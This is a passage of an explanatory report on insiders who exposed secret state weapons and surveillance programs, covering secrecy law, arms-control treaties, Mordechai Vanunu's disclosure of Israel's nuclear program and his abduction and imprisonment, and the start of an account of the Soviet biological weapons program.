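# Insiders who exposed secret state technology programs and what happened to them

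## Who counts as an insider, and what makes a state program secret?

Since the 1980s, a few scientists, technicians and officials have told outsiders about their own governments' secret technology programs. Their disclosures concerned Israel's nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union's biological and chemical weapons, the Russian navy's nuclear waste and electronic surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Some went to newspapers, others to foreign governments, and one worked with an environmental group. Several ended up in prison or exile. Arms control specialists are interested in such people because a government can hide a weapons program from foreign inspectors more easily than from its own staff. Some recent proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would rely partly on laboratory employees to report violations.

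### Whistleblowers, leakers, defectors and spies

An insider is a person who knows about a program from working in it or for the organization that runs it, such as a reactor technician or a contractor who maintains an agency's computers. A whistleblower is an insider who reveals what they believe, rightly or wrongly, is wrongdoing or a public danger to an authority, an organization or the public. A defector is an insider who leaves their country and tells a foreign government what they know. A spy also gives information to a foreign government, but does so secretly and usually stays in their post. "Leaker" is the loosest term and covers anyone who passes secret information to the press or the public without permission, for whatever reason.

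*Why Spy Now?* (Wilder, 2017), an essay by a psychologist in the CIA's own journal, distinguishes espionage from leaking largely by who receives the secrets. A spy gives them to a party that the spy understands to be working against his or her country, usually through a handler, an intelligence officer whose job is to keep the spy undetected and the material flowing. A leaker makes the material public through journalists or the internet, and most leakers are unpaid.

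Motive is a poorer guide. Wilder attributes both spying and leaking to personality flaws, a life crisis and an opportunity, but limits that account to self-serving spies and excludes those whom intelligence officers regard as heroic. Motives can also be mixed. A defector may want both to stop a program and to have a better life abroad, and the government left behind has good reason to mention only the second. The labels are disputed too. The American Constitution Society (2018), a US legal group, objected to calling two intelligence community insiders, Reality Winner and Terry Albury, "leakers" because officials use the word to imply wrongdoing.

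An insider's legal position depends heavily on how they disclose the information. In the United States, an employee with classified evidence of misconduct must report it through secure, designated channels, and as VOA explained, one who sends the same evidence to a newspaper is not legally a whistleblower. The Brennan Center's *National Security Whistleblowing* (2013) found that US protections generally do not extend to leaks of classified information, so calling oneself a whistleblower is no defense to a criminal charge. European human rights law is somewhat more protective, since courts there must weigh the public interest in a disclosure against the damage before they approve a punishment. The Tshwane Principles, a set of international guidelines from 2013, go further and would protect officials from retaliation for exposing government abuses in the public interest, according to the Open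 Society Justice Initiative's *New Principles Address the Balance between National Security and the Public's Right*. But the principles are not binding on governments, and they accept that states may keep weapons development secret, as Birchall noted in *Whistleblowers and Secrets*.

Edward Snowden, a contractor who gave NSA documents to journalists in 2013, is a whistleblower to *The Guardian* and many others, but US prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. They had also used this 1917 law against Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow and received a life sentence. The penalties under the Act differ for leaking and spying. Unlawfully disclosing national security information carries up to ten years in prison, while passing it to someone the insider has reason to believe is a foreign government's agent carries up to life, or in some circumstances death (Congressional Research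 Service, *The Protection of Classified Information*, 2023). Ebert (2025), in the law review note *Playing the Same Game*, starts from the Snowden and Hanssen cases and argues that the line between spy and leaker is arbitrary, because secrets do the same damage whether they leave covertly or in print. The argument has some merit, since foreign intelligence services can also read what newspapers publish.

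### How a state keeps a program secret

The first tool is classification, the formal marking of information as secret. The American system is the easiest to describe because the United States publishes its rules, but other states have used similar systems under other names. American officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause, from "damage" to national security for Confidential to "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. To see classified information, a person must pass an eligibility check, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning their work requires that particular information.

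The presidential order behind these rules forbids officials from classifying anything to conceal a violation of law or avoid embarrassment. An employee who thinks a document is wrongly classified may challenge the marking and appeal to a panel. But the panel's members represent agencies that classify documents themselves, such as the CIA and the Defense Department, so few independent people can enforce the rule for a prospective whistleblower.

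Compartments narrow access further. A compartment is a part of a secret program that is closed to everyone the program's managers have not specifically cleared for it, even people with the highest general clearance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community*, US intelligence agencies divide their most sensitive work into control systems, compartments and sub-compartments, and the existence of some programs is known only to those with access. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, described three grades of Pentagon program: those whose existence officials may admit, those whose existence is secret, and "waived" programs, which officials may disclose to only eight senior members of the congressional defense committees.

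Compartmentalization limits how much any one insider can reveal or prove. A technician may be able to photograph a workshop and explain each machine in it, yet know only by rumor what happens to the product in the next building. An institute's director sees more of the program but may still know little about the military plans it serves. Insiders' testimony therefore tends to be firm about their own work and secondhand about the rest, so anyone checking it has to ask how the witness learned each part.

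Some states also hide a program behind a cover organization, whose innocent public purpose explains the buildings, purchases and hiring. The best-known example is Biopreparat, a massive Soviet research organization for biological weapons. Moscow began setting it up in the mid-1970s under the pretense that it did civilian work, as Hoffman (2010) described in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. Such a cover is plausible in biology because civilian and military laboratories use much of the same equipment. Internal documents that Hoffman obtained show that Soviet officials also misled one another about the program, including in a memo to President Mikhail Gorbachev.

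Contracts and criminal law keep people quiet after they have learned secrets. Employees of US agencies sign nondisclosure agreements, and some must submit anything they write for publication to official review, sometimes even after they leave the job. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA employee's profits from a book he had not submitted for review, although the agency conceded that the book contained nothing classified. An agency can also withdraw a security clearance, which often ends a career. Prosecutors can use the Espionage Act or narrower statutes, such as one that provides up to five years in prison for removing classified material to keep it in an unauthorized place. No single US law bans every disclosure of classified information. Israel and Russia have charged insiders with treason.

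### What three treaties forbid

A secret weapons program breaks international law only if the state has accepted a rule against it, not merely because it is secret. Three treaties contain most of the relevant rules.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids its members to make or acquire nuclear weapons, except the five that already had them (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). Those five agreed to negotiate toward disarmament. Almost every state belongs to the treaty, but Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the members that have no nuclear weapons. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explained that each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and that inspectors then measure the material, seal containers and install cameras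 to confirm that nothing has gone missing. Undeclared sites are harder to check. Under the standard agreement the agency may ask for a special inspection, but in practice it does so only when it already has credible evidence of a violation. States that accept a further agreement, the Additional Protocol, open nearly any location to inspectors.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids all its members, including those with nuclear weapons, to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins for hostile purposes. Well over 180 states have joined. Research on vaccines and protection remains legal, so whether an experiment is lawful can depend on its purpose. The convention has no inspection system. Bansak (2012) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this gap leaves governments looking for other ways to make biotechnology transparent. A member that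 suspects another of a breach can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia holds a veto, as the Soviet Union did.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It bans members from developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. All but four states have joined; Israel signed but did not ratify, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan stayed out. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague, inspects the sites that members declare. Any member may also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site based on a specific allegation, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

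Of these disclosures, only those about Soviet biological weapons revealed a clear treaty breach. Moscow had signed the 1972 convention and built Biopreparat anyway. Mordechai Vanunu exposed Israel's nuclear weapons, which did not breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty because Israel had never signed it. The chemical treaty was not yet open for signature when Vil Mirzayanov, a Russian chemist, wrote about a program to develop new nerve agents. Alexander Nikitin, a former Russian naval officer, wrote about nuclear waste and submarine accidents, which none of the three treaties cover. Snowden's documents raised questions of domestic law and the right to privacy. A treaty breach gives other governments formal grounds to demand an answer. Without one, they have only diplomacy, and much of the pressure has to come from courts, legislatures and voters at home, if the state has any that are independent.

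### Why treaty verification needs people

Treaty verification, or checking that the parties to an agreement comply, relies heavily on satellites and instruments. These work best for large, distinctive objects such as missile silos, and less well for finding out what a building is for. A satellite image can show that a structure has the size, heat and guard posts expected of a uranium enrichment plant, but the structure may still have an innocent purpose. People who work in the building know its purpose, as well as what the managers ordered, whom they recruited and what they told staff to say to visitors. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a Princeton University workshop report, listed hiring, procurement and the nature of the scientific work among the things insiders can monitor.

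The IAEA's record partly supports this. Baker counted four states in which the agency had investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities: Syria, North Korea, Iran and Iraq. Tips from national intelligence agencies wholly or mainly prompted the investigations in the first three. In Iraq, inspectors had exceptional UN powers after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency's ordinary procedures did not lead it to the site in any of the four cases. However, intelligence agencies rarely say where a tip came from, and tips also come from satellites and intercepted messages. These cases therefore show how much inspectors depend on outside information, but not how much of that information originally came from insiders.

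An insider's tip also has to reach someone who can investigate it. Nuclear inspectors who receive a tip can ask for access and swipe surfaces for traces of uranium, which can provide physical evidence to support one person's word. Biological weapons have no such inspectorate, so when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989, the British and American governments had to raise his account with Moscow themselves.

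The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who worked on the atomic bomb during the Second World War and later campaigned for disarmament, made the fullest case for a treaty that relies on insiders. In *Societal Verification*, Rotblat (1993) argued that technical checks could verify deep cuts in nuclear arsenals but could never be reliable enough for a complete ban, under which even a few hidden bombs would give a cheat great power. Because a hidden arsenal needs many skilled people, Rotblat proposed that the treaty make it every citizen's legal right and duty to report violations to an international authority. He cited a 1958 poll in six democracies in which 84 percent of scientists and engineers said they would report a secret attempt to make nuclear weapons, compared with 69 percent of other people.

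Reporting on one's own government may be far riskier than telling a pollster one would do it. Rotblat conceded that loyalty would hold many people back and that inspectors would need to watch dictatorships more closely. He also worried that a cheating government could swamp the system with hoaxes, and suggested that the authority disregard anonymous reports. That would filter out some false alarms, but it would also exclude insiders who dare not give their names, and they are likely to be most common in the countries where other information is scarcest. Governments have not adopted the scheme. The negotiators of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons did not agree to a proposed clause protecting such reporting. The people who disclosed the programs below therefore had no treaty protecting them.

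| Insider | Program | Year of first disclosure | First outside recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mordechai Vanunu | Israeli nuclear weapons | 1986 | *The Sunday Times*, a British newspaper |
| Vladimir Pasechnik | Soviet biological weapons | 1989 | British government |
| Vil Mirzayanov | Soviet and Russian chemical weapons (the Novichok nerve agents) | 1991 | *Kuranty*, a Moscow newspaper |
| Ken Alibek | Soviet and Russian biological weapons | 1992 | US government |
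| Alexander Nikitin | Nuclear waste and accidents in Russia's Northern Fleet | 1995 | Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group |
| Edward Snowden | NSA surveillance | 2013 | Journalists for *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* |

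## How did Mordechai Vanunu expose Israel's nuclear weapons?

Israel built its nuclear weapons program around a reactor near Dimona, a town in the Negev desert, with French help that began in the 1950s. The government first claimed the site was a textile factory. After an American reconnaissance aircraft photographed the reactor's dome in 1960, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion admitted that the reactor existed but said it was for medicine and industry, according to MERIP, a magazine on Middle Eastern politics. American inspectors visited in the 1960s but didn't find the plant that extracted plutonium for bombs. One reason, according to Hersh (1991) in *The Samson Option*, was that workers bricked over the elevators down to the plant before foreign visitors arrived.

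By the mid-1980s, foreign specialists and most Israelis generally assumed that Israel had nuclear weapons. In 1986 Vanunu, a technician, became the first person who had worked on the program to describe it publicly without permission.

### What Vanunu could see

Vanunu moved from Morocco to Israel with his family in 1963. He worked at Dimona from 2 November 1976 to 27 October 1985, according to the indictment at his trial, as summarized in the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Peace Group Voices 'Profound Shock' at Vanunu Spy Conviction*. He spent most of those years in Machon 2 ("Institute 2"), the plant that separated plutonium from used reactor fuel. From outside, it was a plain two-story building with a canteen and offices. The plant occupied six levels underground, and only 150 of Dimona's 2,700 employees could enter.

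Vanunu could explain what each unit of the plant did, how fast liquid flowed through the process and how many plutonium "buttons" (small lumps of metal) came out each week. His job did not give him access to the fifth level, where staff shaped plutonium into weapon parts, but Hersh reported that Vanunu got hold of a key and looked around. Unmarked cars took the finished parts away for assembly at a place he could not name. He also said that Dimona enriched uranium, but he had never been inside the areas where this supposedly happened.

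Vanunu's politics had meanwhile moved away from his employer's. Foot's *'No view on it'* dates the break to Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon. Vanunu campaigned for the rights of Arab citizens while studying part-time at the university in Beersheba, and Dimona's security office questioned him three times in 1984. When the plant began making materials for hydrogen bombs, he concluded that Israel was building far more than a last-resort deterrent, without its parliament or public knowing.

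In September 1985 Vanunu smuggled a camera into Dimona and took 57 color photographs, including pictures of a control room and full-sized models of weapon components. Hersh wrote that he wandered undetected for about forty minutes during one overnight shift. *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020* (Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin, 2021) states that he took the pictures on two consecutive nights.

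Accounts of how he left the job differ. Spencer's *Nuclear Treason* (1987) says he quit during a mass layoff, and Hall's *40 years later* (2026), a post for an international physicians' group that opposes nuclear weapons, also says he quit. The 1986 *Sunday Times* article reported that Dimona made him redundant along with 180 others, and the *Encyclopaedia Judaica* entry in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Vanunu Affair* also says he was laid off. In Hersh's account, the fullest, managers laid Vanunu off in 1985, but his union won the job back. A few weeks after he took the photographs, and after he had called for a Palestinian state at a rally, they fired him. The union then negotiated severance pay and a letter confirming his good record. The indictment gives the date he left but not the reason. On balance, Dimona ended his employment, and the negotiated exit may explain why some accounts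 call it a resignation.

### How *The Sunday Times* checked the story

Vanunu left Israel on 19 January 1986 with his films and notes. He traveled through Asia to Sydney, where he lodged at a church and converted to Christianity. Journalists learned of his past, and *The Sunday Times* sent the reporter Peter Hounam to meet him.

The Sunday Times had reason to be nervous because in 1983 it had published extracts from diaries supposedly by Adolf Hitler, which turned out to be forgeries. Publishing a second hoax, this time a false claim that Israel was secretly building a huge nuclear arsenal, could have ruined the editor, Andrew Neil.

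Hounam first questioned Vanunu in Sydney for nearly two weeks. In Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu* (2004), Hounam recalled that Vanunu was careful and admitted when he was asked about things a technician would not know. The two then flew to London for nearly three more weeks of questioning, while a team of reporters looked for supporting evidence.

The paper also brought in Frank Barnaby, a nuclear physicist who had worked at Aldermaston, Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory. Barnaby spent two days with Vanunu looking for scientific flaws in his account. He checked the descriptions of the processes and the consistency of the numbers, and found that the flow rates Vanunu quoted fitted the quantities of plutonium he reported. Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer who had run the Pentagon's atomic test program, studied the photographs and a transcript of the interviews. *Revealed*, the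 resulting article (Hounam, 1986), reported that Taylor found the evidence entirely consistent with an ability to make ten advanced weapons a year. Scientists in Britain's nuclear industry, speaking anonymously, agreed. Israel refused to comment on the evidence but confirmed that Vanunu had worked at Dimona.

These checks were strong evidence that Vanunu's account was genuine, because a technician with an elementary grasp of physics, as Barnaby later described him, would have struggled to invent a working plutonium plant. But they provided little independent confirmation, since nearly all the figures the experts tested came from Vanunu himself. A week after publication, Francis Perrin, who had headed France's atomic energy commission until 1970, independently supported the account by telling the paper that France had built the secret underground plant as well as the reactor.

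Vanunu grew irritated with his minders and upset at the delay caused by all this checking. He began taking walks alone in London, and on one of them he met a woman who said she was an American tourist named Cindy. Meanwhile a rival paper, the *Sunday Mirror*, had got hold of the story. *Mirrorgate*, an article on Hounam's website, calls its version a "spoiler", meant to weaken the impact of the *Sunday Times* investigation. The *Sunday Mirror* described Vanunu as a probable conman and printed his photograph.

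Vanunu, the story's only witness, disappeared on 30 September and was still missing when Neil's senior staff met on Saturday 4 October to decide whether to publish. The political columnist Peter Jenkins insisted that the story was probably a hoax, and the managing editor muttered that it would be "Andrew's Hitler Diaries". Hounam recalled in *Mordechai Vanunu*, an account on his own website, that he had argued the disappearance made the story more credible, since Vanunu had probably been kidnapped. Neil overruled the doubters and cleared the front page and two inside pages for Sunday 5 October.

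### From plutonium to warheads

The article reported that Israel had 100 to 200 nuclear weapons. Vanunu believed the total was above 200, but he had never seen the stockpile, so the paper's experts estimated the number from plutonium output.

Vanunu reported nine plutonium buttons a week, each weighing about 130 grams, from a plant that ran for roughly 35 weeks a year. That comes to about 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, which the paper took to be enough for ten bombs. The plant had operated for about two decades, and ten bombs a year for ten to twenty years gives 100 to 200 bombs.

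This assumes that output in earlier years matched what Vanunu saw, that every button contained new plutonium, and that all of it went into bombs. American government analysts doubted the total almost immediately. Z Division, which studied foreign nuclear programs at the Livermore weapons laboratory, accepted Vanunu's account but saw no sign in his photographs of the extra cooling the reactor would have needed to produce that much plutonium. Vanunu had told the newspaper about a new cooling unit, but Z Division did not receive that part of the interview. American specialists had separately learned of a new cooling unit in about 1980. Even so, some experts told Hersh that Vanunu's weekly figure might be a peak and that normal output could be 16 to 20 kilograms a year.

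In a much later study, Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin reached nearly the same number by a different method. They used Vanunu's figures for the flow of liquid through the plant and the plutonium it contained to calculate production of about 21 kilograms a year. After comparing this with a computer model of the reactor, they judged the newspaper's 40 kilograms most likely wrong because it would have required impractical amounts of fuel and power. They suggest that some of the buttons contained old plutonium, which Israel was recasting for newer weapons without Vanunu's knowledge. They acknowledge a weakness in their own reconstruction, which still assumes that Israel upgraded the reactor's cooling, although satellite images show no new cooling towers since 1971.

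They estimate that Israel had made about 390 kilograms of plutonium by the end of 1986. At five kilograms per weapon, the figure they use elsewhere, that would be enough for just under 80 warheads, so the newspaper's range was probably too high. But according to Hersh, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had been estimating only 24 to 30 warheads in the early 1980s, so Vanunu's evidence correctly suggested a larger arsenal than the agencies had estimated.

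Most present estimates are also below the 1986 range. Kristensen and Norris (2014) concluded that many public claims about the arsenal were exaggerated and put it at about 80 warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) lists 90 for January 2026. The uncertainty is large, however, and Kristensen and Korda noted in *Israeli nuclear forces* that some analysts estimate as many as 300. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin estimated that Israel had produced about 830 kilograms of plutonium by the end of 2020, enough for 150 to 190 warheads, but it need not have used all of it in weapons.

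### Did everyone already know?

People on opposite sides of the case have played down how much Vanunu revealed. Hall, who supports him, wrote that the information was not new to informed circles in Britain and the United States. Gerald Steinberg, an Israeli political scientist who defends the government's policy, argued in JCFA's *The Vanunu Myths and Israeli Deterrence Policy* (2004) that he gave away few real secrets, if any. Vanunu's lawyer told the court that he had disclosed nothing new.

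Informed circles already knew that Israel had the bomb. MERIP listed a series of earlier reports, including a CIA conclusion that Israel had begun extracting plutonium during the 1970s. But those circles did not know the scale of the program. An American intelligence official who had followed it since the late 1960s told Hersh that it was "much more extensive than we thought". Weapons designers at two American laboratories built replicas from Vanunu's pictures of the models and concluded that Israel could make a neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation. American intelligence had previously lacked extensive evidence that Israel could build thermonuclear weapons.

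Little of this interest showed in public. The United States did not accept the newspaper's total, and it had a legal reason not to look too closely. Hounam pointed to the Symington Amendment, a US law that restricts military aid to countries that acquire nuclear weapons illicitly, which an open Israeli admission could have triggered. He also complained that the British government did nothing about the abduction of Vanunu, who had been lured from London. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, most Western governments thought it unwise to press Israel on nuclear weapons while also pressing it to give up territory to the Palestinians.

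### Why nuclear ambiguity survived

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Its officials say only that Israel will not be the first to "introduce" them into the Middle East, without defining the word. This policy, usually called nuclear ambiguity or opacity, lets Israel keep neighboring states afraid of the weapons without declaring them. Steinberg argued that it also reduced friction with the United States and avoided a regional arms race. The United States has accepted the policy since 1969, when President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a quiet understanding.

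The policy depends on Israeli officials saying nothing, not on outsiders being ignorant, so a newspaper article could not end it as long as the government stayed silent. Foreign governments also had no treaty breach to challenge. The weapons were popular in Israel. MERIP cited a poll from about a decade before the article in which 77 percent of Israelis said their country should have the bomb if it did not already.

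The disclosure may even have made the policy more effective, since many foreign governments raised their estimates of Israel's strength. Some people therefore suspected that Israel had let Vanunu leak on purpose. But the Israeli security journalist Yossi Melman told the Jewish Journal that the people guarding Dimona "simply messed up". Israel's severe response also makes a deliberate leak hard to believe.

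That response undercut the official silence somewhat. European peace activists said at the time that convicting Vanunu amounted to admitting he had told the truth. Steinberg, from the other side, similarly argued that abducting Vanunu added to his credibility and that Israel might have done better to ignore and ridicule him. Forty years after publication, Israel still has not acknowledged the weapons.

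### Abduction, trial and prison

The Israeli government learned of the leak before the article appeared. Hersh reported that an Israeli agent posing as an American journalist obtained copies of the photographs in London. The copies went to Prime Minister Shimon Peres, who ordered Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, to bring Vanunu home. Mossad was told not to seize him in Britain because this might damage relations with Margaret Thatcher's government. So "Cindy", whom *The Sunday Times* later identified as an American-born Mossad agent named Cheryl Bentov, suggested a holiday in Italy.

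They flew to Rome on 30 September 1986. Two men overpowered Vanunu in an apartment there, handcuffed him and injected him with a sedative. That night their colleagues smuggled him onto a boat off the Italian coast, and he was at sea when his story came out on 5 October. An interrogator in Israel later thrust a copy of the newspaper into his hands.

For weeks Israel would not say where Vanunu was. The Guardian's *Israeli technician 'held for disclosing secrets'* (1986) reported on 27 October that an Australian clergyman, who had gone to Israel to search for him, had heard that he was in custody. The government confirmed this in November but did not explain how he had got there. On the way to court, Vanunu told the press himself by holding his palm against the window of a police van. On it he had written the date, time and flight of his trip to Rome. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986)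 reported that December that Italy had asked whether Israel had violated Italian sovereignty, and that Israel had promised "clarifications". Meanwhile, the Israeli military censor asked police to investigate a British journalist over the report that Vanunu had been kidnapped.

The trial began behind closed doors on 30 August 1987. Vanunu was charged with treason and espionage, specifically with aiding an enemy in wartime and with collecting and passing on secret information with intent to harm state security. The defense said he had wanted to start a debate in Israel, not to harm it. Hounam testified that Vanunu had sold nothing to a foreign power. Steinberg replied years later that Vanunu had still sold information to journalists, and that he was no whistleblower because he never alleged that his employer had broken the law. He is a whistleblower under the definition used here because he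 believed he was revealing a public danger, though the newspaper's payment gave his critics an easy argument.

In March 1988 three judges found Vanunu guilty on all counts and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, counted from 1986. They made only one sentence of their 60-page verdict public. He spent about the first eleven and a half years in solitary confinement, according to Amnesty International. No daylight reached his cell during the first 30 months, and a fluorescent lamp burned around the clock. Hounam saw from Vanunu's letters that his mental health was declining, and saw it improve quickly once the isolation ended.

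### Restrictions after 2004

Vanunu served his full term and left prison on 21 April 2004. The authorities had considered holding him without charge, but the attorney general rejected that as illegal. Two days before his release, the interior minister barred him from leaving Israel for a year. A general used British-era emergency regulations from 1945 to forbid him to discuss Dimona, approach embassies or talk to foreigners. The government has renewed the restrictions ever since.

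Vanunu repeatedly broke the restrictions placed on him, often by giving interviews. A court sentenced him to community service for meeting foreigners, including journalists and his Norwegian girlfriend. He did not do the service, saying he feared assault, and on 23 May 2010 he went back to prison for three months, as Index on Censorship's *Mordechai Vanunu jailed again in Israel* (2010) reported. In 2016 prosecutors charged him again, over a meeting with two Americans three years earlier and an interview with an Israeli television channel. The channel said the military censor had approved the broadcast.

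Norway, Sweden and Ireland turned down his asylum applications because they could not consider a request from someone outside their territory, and Israel would not let him travel to make one. In 2015 he married his girlfriend, the theology professor Kristin Joachimsen, and applied to join her in Norway. Norway agreed in 2017 to let him live in Oslo, according to The Irish Times' *Nuclear whistleblower Vanunu denied permission to leave Israel*, but Israel refused to let him leave.

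Since 2004, the state has argued in court that Vanunu still knows secrets he has not revealed and that he wants to reveal them. Judges have accepted this argument each time, and one panel added that he had shown several times that he could not be trusted. In December 2019, the High Court again rejected his petition to leave Israel after material from the state persuaded it on both points, but it urged the government to look for ways to ease his conditions. Steinberg suggested that the names of Vanunu's former co-workers are one kind of secret that might still matter.

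Barnaby and Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who wanted a treaty to protect people who report hidden weapons, had answered the technical part of this argument in sworn statements in 2004. According to Secrecy News' *Physicists Speak Up for Mordechai Vanunu* (2004), Barnaby said that Vanunu knew what a technician would know "and no more", and that Israel would have changed its weapon designs considerably since he left Dimona in 1985. Amnesty International (2016) called the restrictions arbitrary and said they punished him again for the same offense, in breach of an international covenant that Israel has accepted. Human Rights Watch conceded that he might still owe his former employer secrecy, but argued that the state should prosecute him if he broke that duty, not punish him in advance on evidence his lawyers could not fully see.

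The critics' argument is stronger, at least on the technical secrets. Vanunu's notes and the full set of photographs have long circulated among specialists, and what he knew about the plant is now more than 40 years old. The state may still be right that some of his knowledge never reached the public, since he told *The Sunday Times* more than it printed. Names of colleagues might stay sensitive for longer, but the court's evidence is secret, so outsiders can't judge how much they matter to the case.

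In September 2026 Hall reported that Vanunu, now in his seventies, still could not leave Israel or speak to foreigners without permission, and that the authorities monitored his phone and internet use. For years he had posted online on the first of each month that he was waiting for his freedom. In July 2024 he wrote that the state had renewed the restrictions for another year and that he would post again only when he was free. The account has since disappeared. Kristensen and Korda (2022) believe his treatment has frightened others who know about the program into silence.

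## What did Soviet defectors reveal about biological weapons?

Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek, the two scientists who did most to expose the Soviet biological weapons program, went to Western governments, whereas Vanunu had gone to a newspaper. The public could read Vanunu's evidence within weeks, but those governments kept most of what they learned secret for years while they tried to settle the matter with Moscow.

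### A weapons program with a civilian cover

The Soviet military began working on biological weapons in 1928. In 1971 and 1972, while preparing to sign the treaty banning these weapons, Soviet leaders secretly decided to expand the work. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) attributes the decision partly to the fact that Western biologists were learning to transfer genes between organisms. The Defense Ministry ran its own closed institutes and also directed Biopreparat, an organization founded in 1973 that posed as a pharmaceutical enterprise.

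Biopreparat's institute at Obolensk, near Moscow, worked on bacteria such as plague and anthrax, and its institute at Koltsovo, in Siberia, worked on viruses. Pasechnik's institute in Leningrad studied how to make such agents more effective as weapons. Urban (1993) reported in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* that it used harmless vaccine strains because it was in the middle of a city. Christopher Davis, a British intelligence officer who later questioned Pasechnik, described a network of about 50 establishments, some of which did only legitimate work (Frontline interview, *Dr. Christopher Davis*). Pasechnik put Biopreparat's staff at 25,000. In their 2012 history of the program, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas counted 65,000 people across all the ministries involved, according to a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*.

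Every secret activity had a "legend", the Soviet term for a cover story. If a local official grew curious about a Biopreparat institute, its managers would say that it did secret research on defending the country against germ attack. The lie was plausible because the Soviet Union did have a legal defensive program. Zilinskas found that most of the scientists and technicians did not know the ultimate purpose of their work either.

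### What Western agencies believed before 1989

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969. Davis argued in *Nuclear blindness* (1999) that Western governments then stopped paying attention to the threat, closing intelligence desks, cutting budgets and letting their specialists retire. In 1979 a senior British official was still calling the threat "nebulous".

Accounts of how much the agencies knew by the 1980s differ in tone. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in the later inspections, recalled an "impressive catalogue" of intelligence in *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002). In *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas judge American intelligence "meager and often of dubious value" for the 1970s and only a little better for the 1980s, but they could read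 only what the agencies had declassified. Davis's description probably reconciles the two accounts. He told Frontline that analysts knew "quite a lot of the bones" but lacked detail about the weapons.

The analysts also had trouble persuading anyone, largely because of a dispute over the cause of an anthrax outbreak. In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Rumors reached the West that October through a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), American analysts went back over satellite images from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city. They concluded that the site had accidentally released anthrax spores into the air. Moscow replied in March 1980 that people had eaten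 meat from infected livestock, which private sellers had sold illegally.

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime opponent of biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He thought the Soviet explanation, contaminated meat, might well be true. Textbooks gave the incubation period of anthrax as five to seven days, but new cases had appeared for about six weeks. People exposed to a passing cloud of spores should all have fallen ill at about the same time, whereas contaminated meat could have been refrigerated and eaten over several weeks. In an interview decades later, Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, Meselson recalled noticing in 1980 that four of the villages where animals had died lay in a straight line, which he thought a highway might explain.

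There were other reasons for doubt. Anthrax was common among livestock in the region, and veterinarians had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. An American physicist living in Sverdlovsk at the time noticed nothing unusual. The intelligence agencies relied mostly on secondhand reports from Soviet doctors. They had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that Meselson helped discredit.

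In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet physicians who had handled the outbreak to present their case to American scientists. They showed autopsy photographs of damaged intestines and said that investigators had found contaminated meat in some patients' refrigerators. In *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson (1988) called their account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks, and the next year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. He later said that he had never made up his mind and had only wanted to visit the city, although his article and testimony were firmer than that.

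Meselson reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. His wife, the anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin, used a KGB list of names and addresses to visit the victims' families, and the team plotted where each person had lived and worked. Nearly all had been inside a narrow strip running south from Compound 19, and the villages with dead livestock lay further along the same line. Weather records showed only one day when the wind had blown steadily in that direction. Studies from the 1950s, which specialists had overlooked, indicated that inhaled spores could take weeks to cause illness, which explained the timing of the cases. The team published its conclusion that the spores had escaped from the military site in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994). American specialists still thought Meselson had greatly underestimated the amount released.

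The intelligence agencies had been right about the cause, though some of their evidence was weak. Meselson's reasoning was also respectable, but his best data came from a government that was concealing the cause, and he could not check the data until that government was gone.

### Pasechnik in Paris

Pasechnik was a physicist by training. In the mid-1970s the Soviet authorities offered him his own institute, with the freedom to recruit the best staff and buy Western equipment. Nobody told him directly what it was for, but he told Urban that he worked it out from top-secret documents. According to his obituary in The Times, *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001), the arrival of military officers had also made him suspicious. At first he accepted the work as necessary to keep pace with the Americans. Later he tried to move the institute into medical research, but his superiors would not let him test a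 possible cancer drug.

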